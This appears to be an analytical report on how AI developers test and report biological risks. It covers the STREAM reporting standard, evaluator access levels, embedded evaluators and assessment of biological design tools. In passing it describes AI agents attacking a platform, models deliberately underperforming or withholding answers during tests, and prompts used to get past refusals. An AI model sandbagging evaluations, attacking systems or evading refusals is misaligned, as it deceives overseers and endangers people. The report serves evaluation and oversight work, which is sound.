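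A second figure in the report does not settle the matter. Anthropic also gave a "raw uplift" of 0.8. The obvious meaning of raw uplift is the score with AI minus the score without it, but here that would be 125 − 25, or 100 percentage points. Ho and Berg guess that Anthropic divided this difference by the score with AI:

(125 − 25) ÷ 125 = 0.8

That fits, as it would with any baseline, because when a score grows fivefold, four-fifths of the new score is always gain. The 0.8 therefore gives no information about where the scale ends.

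Anthropic could have cleared this up by stating the highest possible score, and it is hard to see how that could help an attacker. The practical harm was probably small, because Anthropic did not rely on the threshold. It applied stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out the danger, a decision that Ho and Berg thought largely justified. Outsiders could question Anthropic's arithmetic only because the company had published some of it. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had given no clear thresholds for individual tests.

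### A standard for reports

STREAM is an attempt to make such gaps easier to see. Its authors come from organisations including METR, SecureBio and GovAI, and they consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The current version is meant for benchmarks, and offers only preliminary advice on uplift trials. It has 28 criteria in six categories:

- *Threat relevance* covers the threat model, what a score could prove and a sample question.
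- *Test construction* covers the number and type of questions, who wrote the answers and how the marking worked.
- *Elicitation* covers the exact version of the model, the safeguards in force, and the prompts and tools.
- *Model performance* covers the scores, their uncertainty and the effect of changing the test conditions.
- *Baseline performance* covers the people or models used for comparison, or the reason for having none.
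- *Interpretation* covers the developer's conclusion, what would have changed it, any internal disagreement and how long staff had to consider the results.

A multiple-choice test with a human baseline has to meet only 20 of the criteria, because the rest apply to tests marked by people or an AI, or to tests without a human baseline.

Each criterion has a minimum and a longer list of details for full credit. A report gets one point if it meets the minimum and gives all or most of the further details, half a point if it meets only the minimum, and nothing otherwise. For the human baseline, the minimum is the number of people and their qualifications. For full credit, the developer also has to explain how it recruited them and disclose anything likely to bias the sample, such as drawing them all from one research group. The information must be in the report itself, even if the designers of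 the benchmark have published it elsewhere.

Developers can leave out sensitive material without losing marks if they say that they have shown it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body provides a statement about it for the report. They can also black out the dangerous parts of sample questions. In one invented example, the pathogen's name and the steps of the procedure are missing, but the reader can still see what kind of answer the question requires, how long the missing steps are and how difficult the question is compared with the rest of the test.

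McCaslin and colleagues tried the marking scheme on several existing reports to check that the wording was clear, but their example of a marked report is stylised. They consider a report adequate for independent scrutiny only if it satisfies every criterion. They also stress that the standard measures only reporting, so a developer could earn full marks for an honest account of a bad test or a dangerous model.

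### Two reports from 2026

Meta and Reflection both used the text-only questions from the Virology Capabilities Test, so it is possible to compare how they reported the same benchmark. Marking their biology sections against a selection of STREAM's criteria, and giving both companies the benefit of the doubt, produces these results:

| What STREAM asks for | Meta | Reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Partial: describes attackers by skill, but doesn't link this test to one of them | Partial: describes an attacker only for a separate trial with people |
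| What a score could prove | None | Partial: says what the test leaves out, but gives no threshold |
| Sample question | None | None |
| Number of questions | Partial: 101, without the full total | Full: 107 of 279, because the rest need images |
| Scoring | Partial: several answers can be right | Full: gives the exact marking rule |
| Prompts and settings | Full: lists them for each model | Partial: says it used each model's recommended settings |
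| Safeguards in force | Partial: reports few refusals and no attempt to retrain the model | Partial: describes the safety training, but doesn't count refusals on this test |
| Uncertainty | At least partial: gives 95 per cent intervals | None in the text: averages three runs |
| Who the experts were | None | None |
| What would have changed the conclusion | None | None |
| Time to consider the results | None | None |

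Neither company would meet the standard on this evidence, though both reports are far more informative than what Meta said about Llama 4. Most of the gaps would take a sentence or two to fill. For instance, either company could have copied the details SecureBio has published about the experts who took the test. Meta's table instead gives the experts' score as 22 per cent, plus or minus zero. The zero is presumably a quirk of the table's layout, but a reader could think the figure is exact, when it comes from only a few dozen people.

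Confidence intervals would have helped Reflection's readers, too. Beam scored 61 per cent on the test about human pathogens, the highest of 13 models. The test has only 100 questions, so the margin of error is probably eight to ten percentage points either way. Reflection notes that only one point separated the top five models, so their order is very weak evidence of which is best.

The row on safeguards is probably the most important for these two models, because anyone can download and retrain them. Meta says it did not test a version retrained to cause harm because it assumed an attacker would not be an expert in developing language models. Reflection lists further training among Beam's intended uses, but its biology section does not report tests on a version with the refusals trained out. Reflection commissioned automated attacks on the model, which succeeded in fewer than half of the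 biological and chemical scenarios. But these attacks relied on prompts to get past the model's refusals, which is unnecessary for someone who can alter the model. STREAM also asks developers of open-weight models to predict how much their models might improve over the next one to two years, and neither biology section includes such a prediction.

### No worse than the others

Both companies based their conclusion on a comparison with other open-weight models. Meta found that its model did no better than three others and called the risk "moderate". Reflection found that Beam's abilities fell within the existing range and called its effect on risk "limited".

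There is a good case for this approach with an open-weight release, because if an attacker can already download an equally capable model, releasing another may change little. But McCaslin and colleagues warn of a "ratcheting" effect, in which comparison models keep improving and make a worrying level of ability look normal.

The two reports show how much the standard of comparison can change. Both companies used three SecureBio tests, covering molecular biology, virology and human pathogens, though the virology questions were not exactly the same. Meta's model scored 33, 24 and 31 per cent, about the same as human experts, while Beam scored 49, 52 and 61 per cent, well above them. Both companies still reached similar conclusions, because the other models available for comparison had also improved. Meta's report is dated May 2026, but its three comparison models all came out in 2025, so its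 comparison was stricter than one with the newest models would have been.

Comparing a model with others can show that releasing it makes little difference, but an absolute threshold is needed to tell whether overall risk has become unacceptable. Neither report gives such a threshold for these tests.

### A trial that proves less than it claims

Reflection also ran a small trial with people, a type of test that STREAM's benchmark criteria do not cover. Twenty people without scientific training had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historic pandemic virus, and none of them did any laboratory work. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an open-weight model from another company.

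The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. But nine of the ten people using Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten using Kimi K3, and one person's score of 56 made up about 85 per cent of the Kimi K3 group's total. Reflection reports all this, says the result is not statistically significant, and concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift.

That conclusion is too strong, because the trial had no group that worked without AI and was too small to rule out a substantial effect. One of the ten people using Beam scored above zero, which is compatible with a true rate from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The trial supports the narrower claim that Beam did not appear to help more than Kimi K3. Still, readers can see the problem only because Reflection published the individual scores along with the average.

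### Reasons for keeping quiet

Developers have real reasons to withhold information, but each reason covers only certain details.

The most serious reason for withholding details of biological tests is that some of them are hazardous. A list of the steps where a model gives good advice could show an attacker which steps to ask it about, and a description of how testers got round its refusals would be worse. This justifies withholding dangerous questions, answers, pathogen details and methods of defeating safeguards, but seldom the number of participants, the range of possible scores or the testers' qualifications. Ho and Berg note, for example, that OpenAI mentioned biological red-teaming of o3 and o4-mini without saying whether the red-teamers were experts.

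Reflection's trial shows that a developer can separate the two kinds of detail. The experts who designed the marking scheme left out some key indicators so that the scheme itself would not be hazardous. Reflection still reports that the scheme had 14 indicators and explains how they contributed to the final score. Because of the omission, a plan could presumably earn a high mark while missing something essential.

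The boundary is not always so clear, because even a table of scores might help an attacker choose which open-weight model to download. The differences in Reflection's table are small, so it would help only slightly, but it would be harder to decide whether to publish results showing that one model was much better than the rest.

Developers also keep questions secret to avoid contamination, in which models learn the answers during training. But they can still describe the topics, format and marking without revealing the questions and answers, and one retired or partly blacked-out question is enough to show readers what the test is like.

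Trade secrets may justify withholding the data used to adapt a model for testing, or the design of an in-house tool, but not the fact that the developer adapted the model or how long it spent trying to get good results. McCaslin and colleagues think that readers need to know at least the general type of data and method, because the phrase "custom fine-tuning" alone gives them very little information.

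Secrecy can't explain every gap. Reflection's report accounts for 99 equipment and software failures during one stage of training but omits the number of experts who set the human baseline on the virology test. Nobody would gain a commercial advantage from that number. More likely, engineers expect to see a record of failures, and nobody asked how many experts there were.

The law can also limit what a developer does or says. McCaslin and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that has no human baseline because export controls restrict who may see its questions, and getting approval would take six to twelve months. Under STREAM, the company can still get full credit by explaining this. Lawyers may also worry that a frank statement about danger will be used against the company in court. That worry could justify careful wording, but if it led the company to omit bad results, the report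 would no longer be useful as evidence of safety.

### Incentives

A developer that finds a dangerous ability may have to delay a release, pay for more safeguards or turn away customers. Ho and Berg argue that this gives companies a reason to test or report too little. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulated emissions tests and the tobacco industry's research. Those cases involved deliberate deception, but honest people can also produce biased reports.

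Suppose a model's true ability is exactly at the threshold for extra safeguards, so a fair test is equally likely to put it above or below. If the score is below, the testing team accepts it. If the score is above, the team suspects a fault, checks the software, runs the test once more and accepts the second score. Half of such teams get a reassuring result the first time, and half of the rest get one the second time. Because the teams check only unwelcome results, the published result is reassuring 75 per cent of the time instead of 50, even though every score is genuine and looking for faults is good practice.

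Time pressure makes this worse. According to press reports that McCaslin and colleagues cite, some safety teams have had only hours or days to consider their results before a release. A team with so little time will probably focus on the results that could delay the release.

STREAM's remedy is for developers to state beforehand what would change their conclusion, either publicly or to a credible outsider. They can still change their minds later, but they have to say so. The incentive would remain, and a company could still choose an easy threshold, but others could at least object to the threshold before anyone knew the result.

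As long as disclosure is voluntary, companies also have an incentive to publish less, because they can avoid scrutiny that way. Anthropic's fivefold threshold drew criticism because Anthropic published it, while the four companies that reported nothing gave critics no calculations to check. A common reporting standard would help by making omissions as easy to see as mistakes, especially if someone other than the developers assessed the reports.

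## What access do outside evaluators need?

People who can only read a developer's report depend on the developer's choice of tests, however well the report is written. They can check the arithmetic and judge whether the conclusion follows from the scores. Evaluators who can use the model can also reword a question, give the model a better tool, or try something the developer never thought of. SecureBio needed access to GPT-6.2 Astra to discover the variant that rarely refused risky tasks.

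Outsiders can also learn a lot without using the model if the developer shows them unpublished evidence. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* is an example from outside biology. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw some of the company's non-public material and concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Someone who read only the public report might have suspected the same, but couldn't have known whether the unpublished evidence filled the gaps.

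Other important facts are about the company, not the model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that it had run these chats without the filters for eleven months. Tests of the public version of Claude would not have revealed this.

### Model access, information and time

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, separate three things an evaluator needs: access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine these into three access levels, each of which adds to the one before:

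| Level | Access to the model | Information | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers, with refusals and filters on or off, and the model's written reasoning | Topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions and tools, how its safeguards work, and brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 |
| AL2 | Further training on the evaluator's own data, the probabilities behind each answer, and the filters' responses | Deployment settings and a detailed account of internal test methods | At least 20 |
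| AL3 | The model's internal calculations and the filters themselves | Contents of the training data, and full reports and transcripts of internal tests | More than 20 |

AL1 is "black-box" access, meaning that the evaluator sees the model's inputs and outputs but not its inner workings. A biology evaluator could give the model SecureBio's virology questions and read its reasoning to see whether its failures came from missing knowledge or from withholding answers. The evaluator could then switch the filters on and see which dangerous answers still got through. But they might miss an ability that appears only after further training, or with a kind of prompt they didn't try. The main security risk is that a thief or a dishonest evaluator could get dangerous help from the version without refusals. The developer also has to spend staff time setting up and supervising the access.

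With AL2, or "grey-box" access, the evaluator can train the model further. Suppose a developer has removed virology papers from the training data and the model does badly on a virology test. The evaluator could train the model on a small set of harmless papers and see how quickly its score recovers. Such tests matter most for open-weight models and models that customers can adapt. The evaluator could still miss internal signs that the model was deliberately underperforming. AL2 also creates new secrets to protect, because an attacker could use a training set that restores a dangerous ability. Competitors could use the model's answer probabilities to work out its size and parts of its design.

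AL3, or "white-box" access, includes a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. An evaluator might find signs in them that the model recognises a dangerous pathogen but is withholding information about it. With full transcripts, an independent virologist could re-mark the answers from a developer's own expert trials. Finding out whether a novice could follow the model's advice at the bench still requires an uplift trial. AL3 also carries the greatest security risks of any access level, since a malicious evaluator might be able to reconstruct parts of the model. Developers can reduce these risks by keeping the model on their own servers or having evaluators work on site. Longer tests need more supervision and may delay a release, and the model may change during testing.

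Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 now. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. They based the levels on public information about current practice, so they may have missed private arrangements. They also say AL1 evaluators have too little time to design or repeat tests, yet they give AL1 and AL2 the same minimum of 20 working days.

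That minimum comes from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Evaluators have often had much less time. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### How a short test can miss an ability

Suppose a model succeeds on 5 per cent of its attempts at a difficult biology task, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is:

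0.95ⁿ

If a model succeeds at a task in 5 per cent of attempts, an evaluator who makes ten attempts will see no successes about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). With sixty attempts, this falls to about 5 per cent of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05). Such a result is a false negative, because the model has the ability but the test doesn't detect it. An evaluator who reports no successes in ten attempts has therefore learned very little about whether the model has an ability this unreliable, which could still matter to a user who keeps trying.

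Marking takes time, particularly when a specialist has to read a long answer. Suppose the evaluator needs three days to set up the test, and one specialist can then mark four attempts a day. Five working days would allow eight attempts, with a 66 per cent chance of missing the ability. Twenty working days would allow 68 attempts and reduce that chance to 3 per cent. Four times as many days allow more than eight times as many attempts because the evaluator sets up the test only once.

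Refusals make the problem worse. If the model refuses four requests in five and succeeds on 5 per cent of the rest, its success rate per attempt falls to 1 per cent. An evaluator making 60 attempts would then miss the ability 55 per cent of the time, and would need about 300 attempts to reduce that to 5 per cent. Turning off the refusals would help as much as making five times as many attempts. In practice, refusals are rarely independent of one another. If a model refuses a particular prompt every time, repeating the prompt won't reveal whether it has the ability.

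Deeper access can sometimes make up for a lack of time. If the answer to a question is a single letter, an evaluator who can see the model's probabilities may be able to read off a 5 per cent chance of a correct answer without running the test sixty times. This doesn't work nearly as well for a long experimental plan, which could be right in many different ways.

### Tests by governments and SecureBio

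The US and UK governments' AI Safety Institutes, both since renamed, tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024. Each institute ran its own tests, which covered biological capabilities and the strength of the safeguards, among other subjects. They published detailed methods and findings four weeks after the release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), too late for outside scientists to question the results before the public got the model. It is unclear whether Anthropic could have blocked publication.

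Anthropic and OpenAI have since given the two institutes more help with testing safeguards. According to Charnock and colleagues, this has included several versions of the filters and information about their design and known weaknesses. But outsiders often can't tell which biological tests the institutes have run on a recent model, how long they had or what they found.

SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra before their release, and its tests of Astra were run with and without the model's biological filters. SecureBio published its findings, but it is unclear whether OpenAI could have blocked publication. SecureBio says that access differs between developers, that companies often decide what evaluators may test, and that nothing requires a developer to act on the findings.

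SecureBio is doing a different job for Anthropic, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story. It has already published a trial review of the previous report, but needs Anthropic's approval to publish the new one. Such a review can expose weak reasoning or missing evidence, but is less likely to reveal an ability that nobody has tested for. It is unclear whether the work includes access to a model without safeguards.

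### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators work inside a company for months, with access to its staff and systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late to catch some dangers. Its main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That attack arose much earlier in development. The argument also applies to biology, because employees and contractors may be using a capable model well before the public can.

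On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. NDTV reports that six METR staff have company equipment, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require them to remove narrowly defined kinds of information. If METR thinks Anthropic has made it remove too much, it can object publicly without revealing the missing material.

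Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR has the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but have similar rights to publish. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the current review.

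OpenAI announced its arrangements on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they mainly assess whether models behave as intended and whether OpenAI would notice if they didn't. None of the four has been assigned to assess biological risks.

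Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI and can publicly explain the limits on their work. They can see only what OpenAI thinks each project needs, which can include unfinished versions of models, source code and training data.

Critics say this falls short of what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for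 embedded work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. That seems fair, since employees do not usually need clearance to speak to a colleague. He considers it plausible that OpenAI has met its separate, weaker commitment under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September.

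The September promises have so far done little to improve biological assessment. At Anthropic, the evaluator with the most relevant expertise has the least access and freedom, and OpenAI's first group has no biology project. SecureBio's ordinary tests before release are still useful, but they aren't embedded evaluation.

### Payment and permission

Anthropic says its evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Its arrangement with Accenture, a consulting firm, fits poorly with this. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least a billion dollars in this kind of work over five years.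 Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use AI, which gives it another reason to stay on good terms with a leading developer.

METR takes no money from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Its funding comes from individual donors, philanthropic organisations and public bodies. But METR depends on the companies for access, and a company that disliked one report could refuse to cooperate on the next.

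The outside evaluator SecureBio helped to develop several biology tests that Anthropic used in its own assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, according to *SecureBio*, an unofficial page of notes on the model's system card. This overlap may be hard to avoid, because few people have the expertise to write such tests. But an evaluator may be slow to notice faults in a test it helped to design, so a second biology reviewer would help.

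Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* notes that the company admits the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is that a bank can't choose its examiner, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose theirs. For this reason, some critics of private auditors would prefer government regulation.

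Control over publication may matter more than money. According to NDTV, both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. If a reviewer needs permission to publish, the public can't tell whether a missing review is unfinished or blocked by the company. METR's right to object to redactions is much better, because readers at least learn that something important may be missing.

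### The risk of leaks

Developers have good reasons to worry about leaks, since every additional person with access is another possible target. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to AI models. The theft shows that evaluators attract attackers, but it isn't evidence that secret models have leaked, because those models were already public.

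Evaluators who work for several developers could also carry knowledge from one to another, even unintentionally. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Clubic reports that this kind of overlap is why Anthropic normally withholds details of its architecture. Anthropic also requires the embedded team to keep its work from other METR researchers, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

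A leak of biological findings could be worse than a leak of trade secrets. Prompts that reliably get dangerous help from one model may also work on others, including open-weight models that nobody can withdraw. Evaluators therefore need to protect their prompts and transcripts at least as carefully as their logins. Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire automatically, records of who opened which files, and rooms where evaluators can read sensitive documents but not take them away.

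With these precautions, a few vetted biologists would probably add little danger. Anthropic contractors had 133 million chats without the biological filters, which created much more exposure, although the models may still have refused some requests. Hazardous findings rarely justify hiding the evaluator's overall conclusion.

### When evaluators disagree

Wider access will also produce more results that seem to contradict each other, because evaluators will test the same model in different configurations. A government that sees only the scores won't know which to use.

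A new working group is trying to make such results easier to compare. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* sets out the group's plans. NTI, a security non-profit, runs the group with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation based in Beijing. SecureBio provides technical advice. The participants come from organisations that develop or carry out biological tests in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Many have had little technical contact with one another.

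The group will work out which conditions must be identical before anyone compares two scores, and which differences evaluators can report and allow for. Some conditions are easy to overlook. For example, a model may score differently when its reasoning effort is "high" instead of "max", and evaluators don't always say which setting they used.

The group plans to produce a reporting template, which should help with these differences. But two tests with "virology" in their names may measure different skills, and better reporting can't make their scores equivalent. The group therefore also plans to examine whether tests measure what their designers intended, whether repeated runs and different graders give similar scores, and how benchmark results relate to uplift trials.

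In another exercise, participants will each decide what the same finding implies for safeguards or release. If they disagree, the group will try to find out whether they interpret the evidence differently, have different attackers in mind, or accept different levels of risk. This could be especially useful because better measurements would resolve only some of these disagreements.

The group's rules limit what it can achieve. It won't test or certify models, and it keeps its list of members private. Participants may discuss only information that is already public, and may not share exact prompts, weaknesses in particular models or unpublished results. These restrictions are sensible for a group that includes organisations from rival countries, and probably make it easier for them to take part. But if two evaluators disagree because of something in their private prompts, they can't discover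 that at a meeting.

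## Why are specialised biological models harder to assess?

Many biological AI models take the sequence of a protein and return another sequence, a predicted shape, or a score for how a mutation might change the protein. Even an expert often can't tell whether the output is right by reading it. Evaluators who disagree about a language model can at least ask it the same question and argue over the answer, but these biological models don't answer questions.

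Suppose a company wants an enzyme that removes stains in cold water. Its design tool proposes 10,000 sequences, of which 100 would work. A second program screens them and passes 80 per cent of the designs that work and 10 per cent of those that don't. That leaves 80 working designs among 1,070, so the company would still have to make and test an average of about 13 enzymes to find each one that worked.

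The number of attempts a design tool needs to produce a working design is a good measure of how useful the tool is and how dangerous it could be. In the RAND study *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) expect the risk to rise as tools need fewer attempts. A company designing enzymes can measure this by making the enzymes and testing them. To measure it for toxins or viruses, an assessor would have to make dangerous ones and test which of them worked.

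Testing a specialised biological model could cause an accident or create dangerous knowledge. Halstead points out in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that people who test chatbots mostly check whether a novice can get information that experts already have. A test of a biological design tool might produce information that no expert had.

Assessors can check some predictions without making anything. For example, they can compare a tool's forecast of how a virus will mutate with the variants that later appear in nature. But they cannot use this method to check a genome that has never existed.

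The usual compromise is to test the model on a harmless stand-in, which the US government has called a "peaceful proxy". This can mislead if the developer left dangerous viruses out of the training data, as some do. The model might then do well on harmless proteins but badly on viral ones until someone trains it on the missing data. It might also do well on both, because related organisms share ancestry and a model may learn about one from another. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* treats the extent of this transfer as an open question.

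### Counting the tools

A few companies build the leading language models, and most of them have staff who assess risk. Biological tools come from far more places. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes a search by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, that found 1,131 tools from 76 countries. The 57 advanced tools the two organisations chose for closer assessment came from 24 countries.

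Many developers are university researchers, whose field encourages them to publish their code and trained parameters. More than 100 people, many of them academic developers, have signed a voluntary commitment to evaluate their models before release. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, says the commitment does not define which capabilities count as dangerous.

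Bengio and colleagues give three percentages for these tools, each with a different denominator:

| Finding | Share | Number | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| High potential for misuse | 23 per cent | 13 | 57 advanced tools |
| Fully open source | 61.5 per cent | 8 | The 13 tools with high potential for misuse |
| Any safeguards | 3 per cent | About 11 | 375 tools in a separate survey |

The first two figures come from the Global Risk Index that RAND Europe and CLTR published in 2025. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 of 57 tools were rated "Red", which gives the first figure, 23 per cent. The 57 were chosen for being advanced, so it would be wrong to extrapolate from them that about 260 of all 1,131 tools are high-risk.

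The finding that most high-risk tools are open source depends on only eight tools, so reclassifying one would move the figure by nearly eight percentage points. The index also counts availability towards a tool's risk score, so a restricted tool is less likely to get a Red rating than an open one with the same abilities. Some of the link between danger and openness therefore comes from the scoring method.

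The 3 per cent figure appears to come from Epoch AI's dataset, which covers more than 360 models, according to Villalobos and Atanasov's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*. Many biological tools only analyse or display data and may not need safeguards, so the figure may be less alarming than it sounds. It would be more useful to know how many of the 13 Red tools have safeguards, but the two surveys can't be combined to find out.

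Epoch AI has since built a larger database of 1,196 models, described in *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*. A language model extracted the details, including any safeguards, from published papers, and people then reviewed the 72 most notable models. For the other 1,124, a safeguard could be missing from the database because the paper didn't mention it or the language model overlooked it.

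### Computing power as a guide to risk

Regulators can roughly identify the most capable language models by how much computing power went into training them, but this works less well for biological models. AlphaFold 2 took about 3 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train, according to *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, a CLTR article by Smith, Rose and colleagues. A US reporting rule from 2023, since revoked, applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences if their training took more than 10²³ operations, which is more than 30 times what AlphaFold 2 used.

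Halstead listed three publicly known models that appeared to exceed the US threshold. RAND later chose two tools to test because the Global Risk Index had marked them as high priorities. Only one of the two was on Halstead's list.

Computing power is a poor basis for comparison partly because the tools do different things. Epoch AI found that the top protein language models, which learn general patterns from large numbers of protein sequences, use about ten times as much training compute as the top specialised models. An assessor can't tell from this which group is more dangerous, because a narrow tool might do one hazardous task very well.

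More computing power may not even make a tool much better at its own task. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* describes the effects of scale in biological models as modest or inconsistent, and reports that experts suspect a shortage of data is the explanation. Pannu and colleagues say the scarcest kind is functional data, meaning measurements of what a sequence does. If data is the main limit, a small model trained on an unusually good new dataset could outperform much larger ones, and a compute threshold would miss it.

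Compute still has some value as a warning sign. At least one of the genome models that researchers later adapted to design viruses was above the US threshold. But a threshold low enough to include AlphaFold 2 would probably also include many harmless tools.

### Reading before testing

If assessors can't identify the dangerous tools by their developer or computing power, they could test every tool, but this would take a lot of work. If each test took two specialists a month, testing 1,131 tools would take almost 190 person-years, and many of the results would be out of date before the work was finished. The specialists would also need many different tests. Smith and colleagues give the example of a test for whether a protein design tool could design new toxins, which would be useless for a tool that assembles genomes.

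One 2024 proposal was to start with published research and expert judgement. Assessors would read what scientists had reported about each kind of tool, and ask specialists which steps towards a weapon it could help with. They would directly test only high-risk groups of tools where the reading left important questions open. If they found a harmful ability, they could write an automated test for it and use that on later models.

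This approach is also safer than a realistic test, which may set out a task that someone making a weapon would have to complete. Writing such a test can itself spread dangerous information. Halstead similarly argues that literature reviews are safer because they don't produce new findings. He would still keep the results private, since a review can draw attention to dangerous work.

The main weakness is that published work lags behind the tools. Zakaria reports that most of the 57 advanced tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research. If those tools arrived at a steady rate, a review six months out of date would miss at least a sixth of the 57.

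The literature is also likely to have gaps where the danger is greatest. Halstead expects much of the work on misuse to remain unpublished or heavily redacted. A review may find no evidence of a dangerous ability because the ability doesn't exist, or because the people who found it decided not to publish.

Expert judgement can fill some of these gaps, but experts disagree. Righetti's reviewers gave very different estimates for the same inputs to his risk model. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which step in making a weapon is the greatest bottleneck. Two panels could therefore read the same papers and rank the tools differently because they disagreed about which step mattered most.

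RAND says existing assessments are mostly static, so it is building an observatory to update its index continuously. Automated searches will look for new tools, and a language model will help sort them before experts review the most important. RAND should then notice new tools sooner, but it will still have to wait for someone to publish evidence of what they can do. It also plans a calculator that developers can use to rate their own tools, but says the result won't be a safety certificate. Relying on published literature seems a sound way to decide which tools to test first, but it is weak grounds for declaring a tool safe.

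### A short list of capabilities

Reviewers also need to decide what to look for. Governments have long used lists of dangerous pathogens to control who may possess them, but Pannu and colleagues advise against assessing models by whether they help with anything on such a list. Biologists can now combine parts of different organisms, so a dangerous design might not match any listed pathogen, and passing a test based on the list could give false reassurance.

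They would instead assess a short list of capabilities, such as helping to make a pathogen spread more easily, regardless of the organism. Their categories come from US policy on risky laboratory research. They give priority to capabilities that could lead to a pandemic in people, or a comparable outbreak in animals or plants. Toxins and pathogens that don't spread can still kill many people, but the harm they do stops on its own.

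This differs from traditional biosafety, which pays more attention to common accidents with smaller consequences. Pannu and colleagues justify the change by pointing to how much harm a pandemic could do and how much effort each evaluation takes. An assessor who followed their order of priority strictly might still neglect a less harmful but much more likely attack.

Evaluators also have to turn each general capability into a test for each type of model, because a question bank suits a chatbot but not a model that outputs DNA. Pannu and colleagues want developers to decide in advance which result would be unacceptable and how they would respond to it. As of 2025, scientists had fully demonstrated and validated only one of the example capabilities on the group's list. The biosecurity evaluation of one large genome model reused a general benchmark for protein prediction.

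Many capabilities of specialised biological models are dual use, so a high score could be a reason both to restrict a tool and to fund it.

### What the AI-designed viruses showed

Genome language models learn from DNA much as chatbots learn from text. Researchers further trained two such models and used them to write complete virus genomes, which they built and tested in a laboratory. BlueDot's *How AI could enable catastrophic pandemics* (2025) reports that 16 of the genomes worked and that several produced viruses more infectious than the natural ones they were modelled on.

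All of these viruses infect bacteria, not people. Bengio and colleagues describe the study as the first use of generative AI to design something on the scale of a whole genome. The study showed that a model can write a genome that functions as a virus, but not that a model can design a virus that infects humans, or that someone without a capable laboratory could repeat the work.

An assessor would most like to know whether the ability carries over to human viruses. The viruses in the experiment infect only bacteria, which made the designs fairly safe to test but also makes the results weak evidence about human disease. Repeating the experiment with human viruses would give a clearer answer, but it could create a virus that is dangerous to people.

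Bengio and colleagues also report that some models can generate designs for pathogens more harmful than their natural equivalents, but they note elsewhere that AI-generated designs often fail to work as intended. Assessors should therefore record whether a finding is a computer prediction, a working laboratory product or evidence of harm in people.

### When an agent operates the tool

Halstead judged at the time that general-purpose AI was not yet mature enough to let a novice operate biological tools. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that coding agents have made this kind of work easier, but that safeguards often hinder legitimate users.

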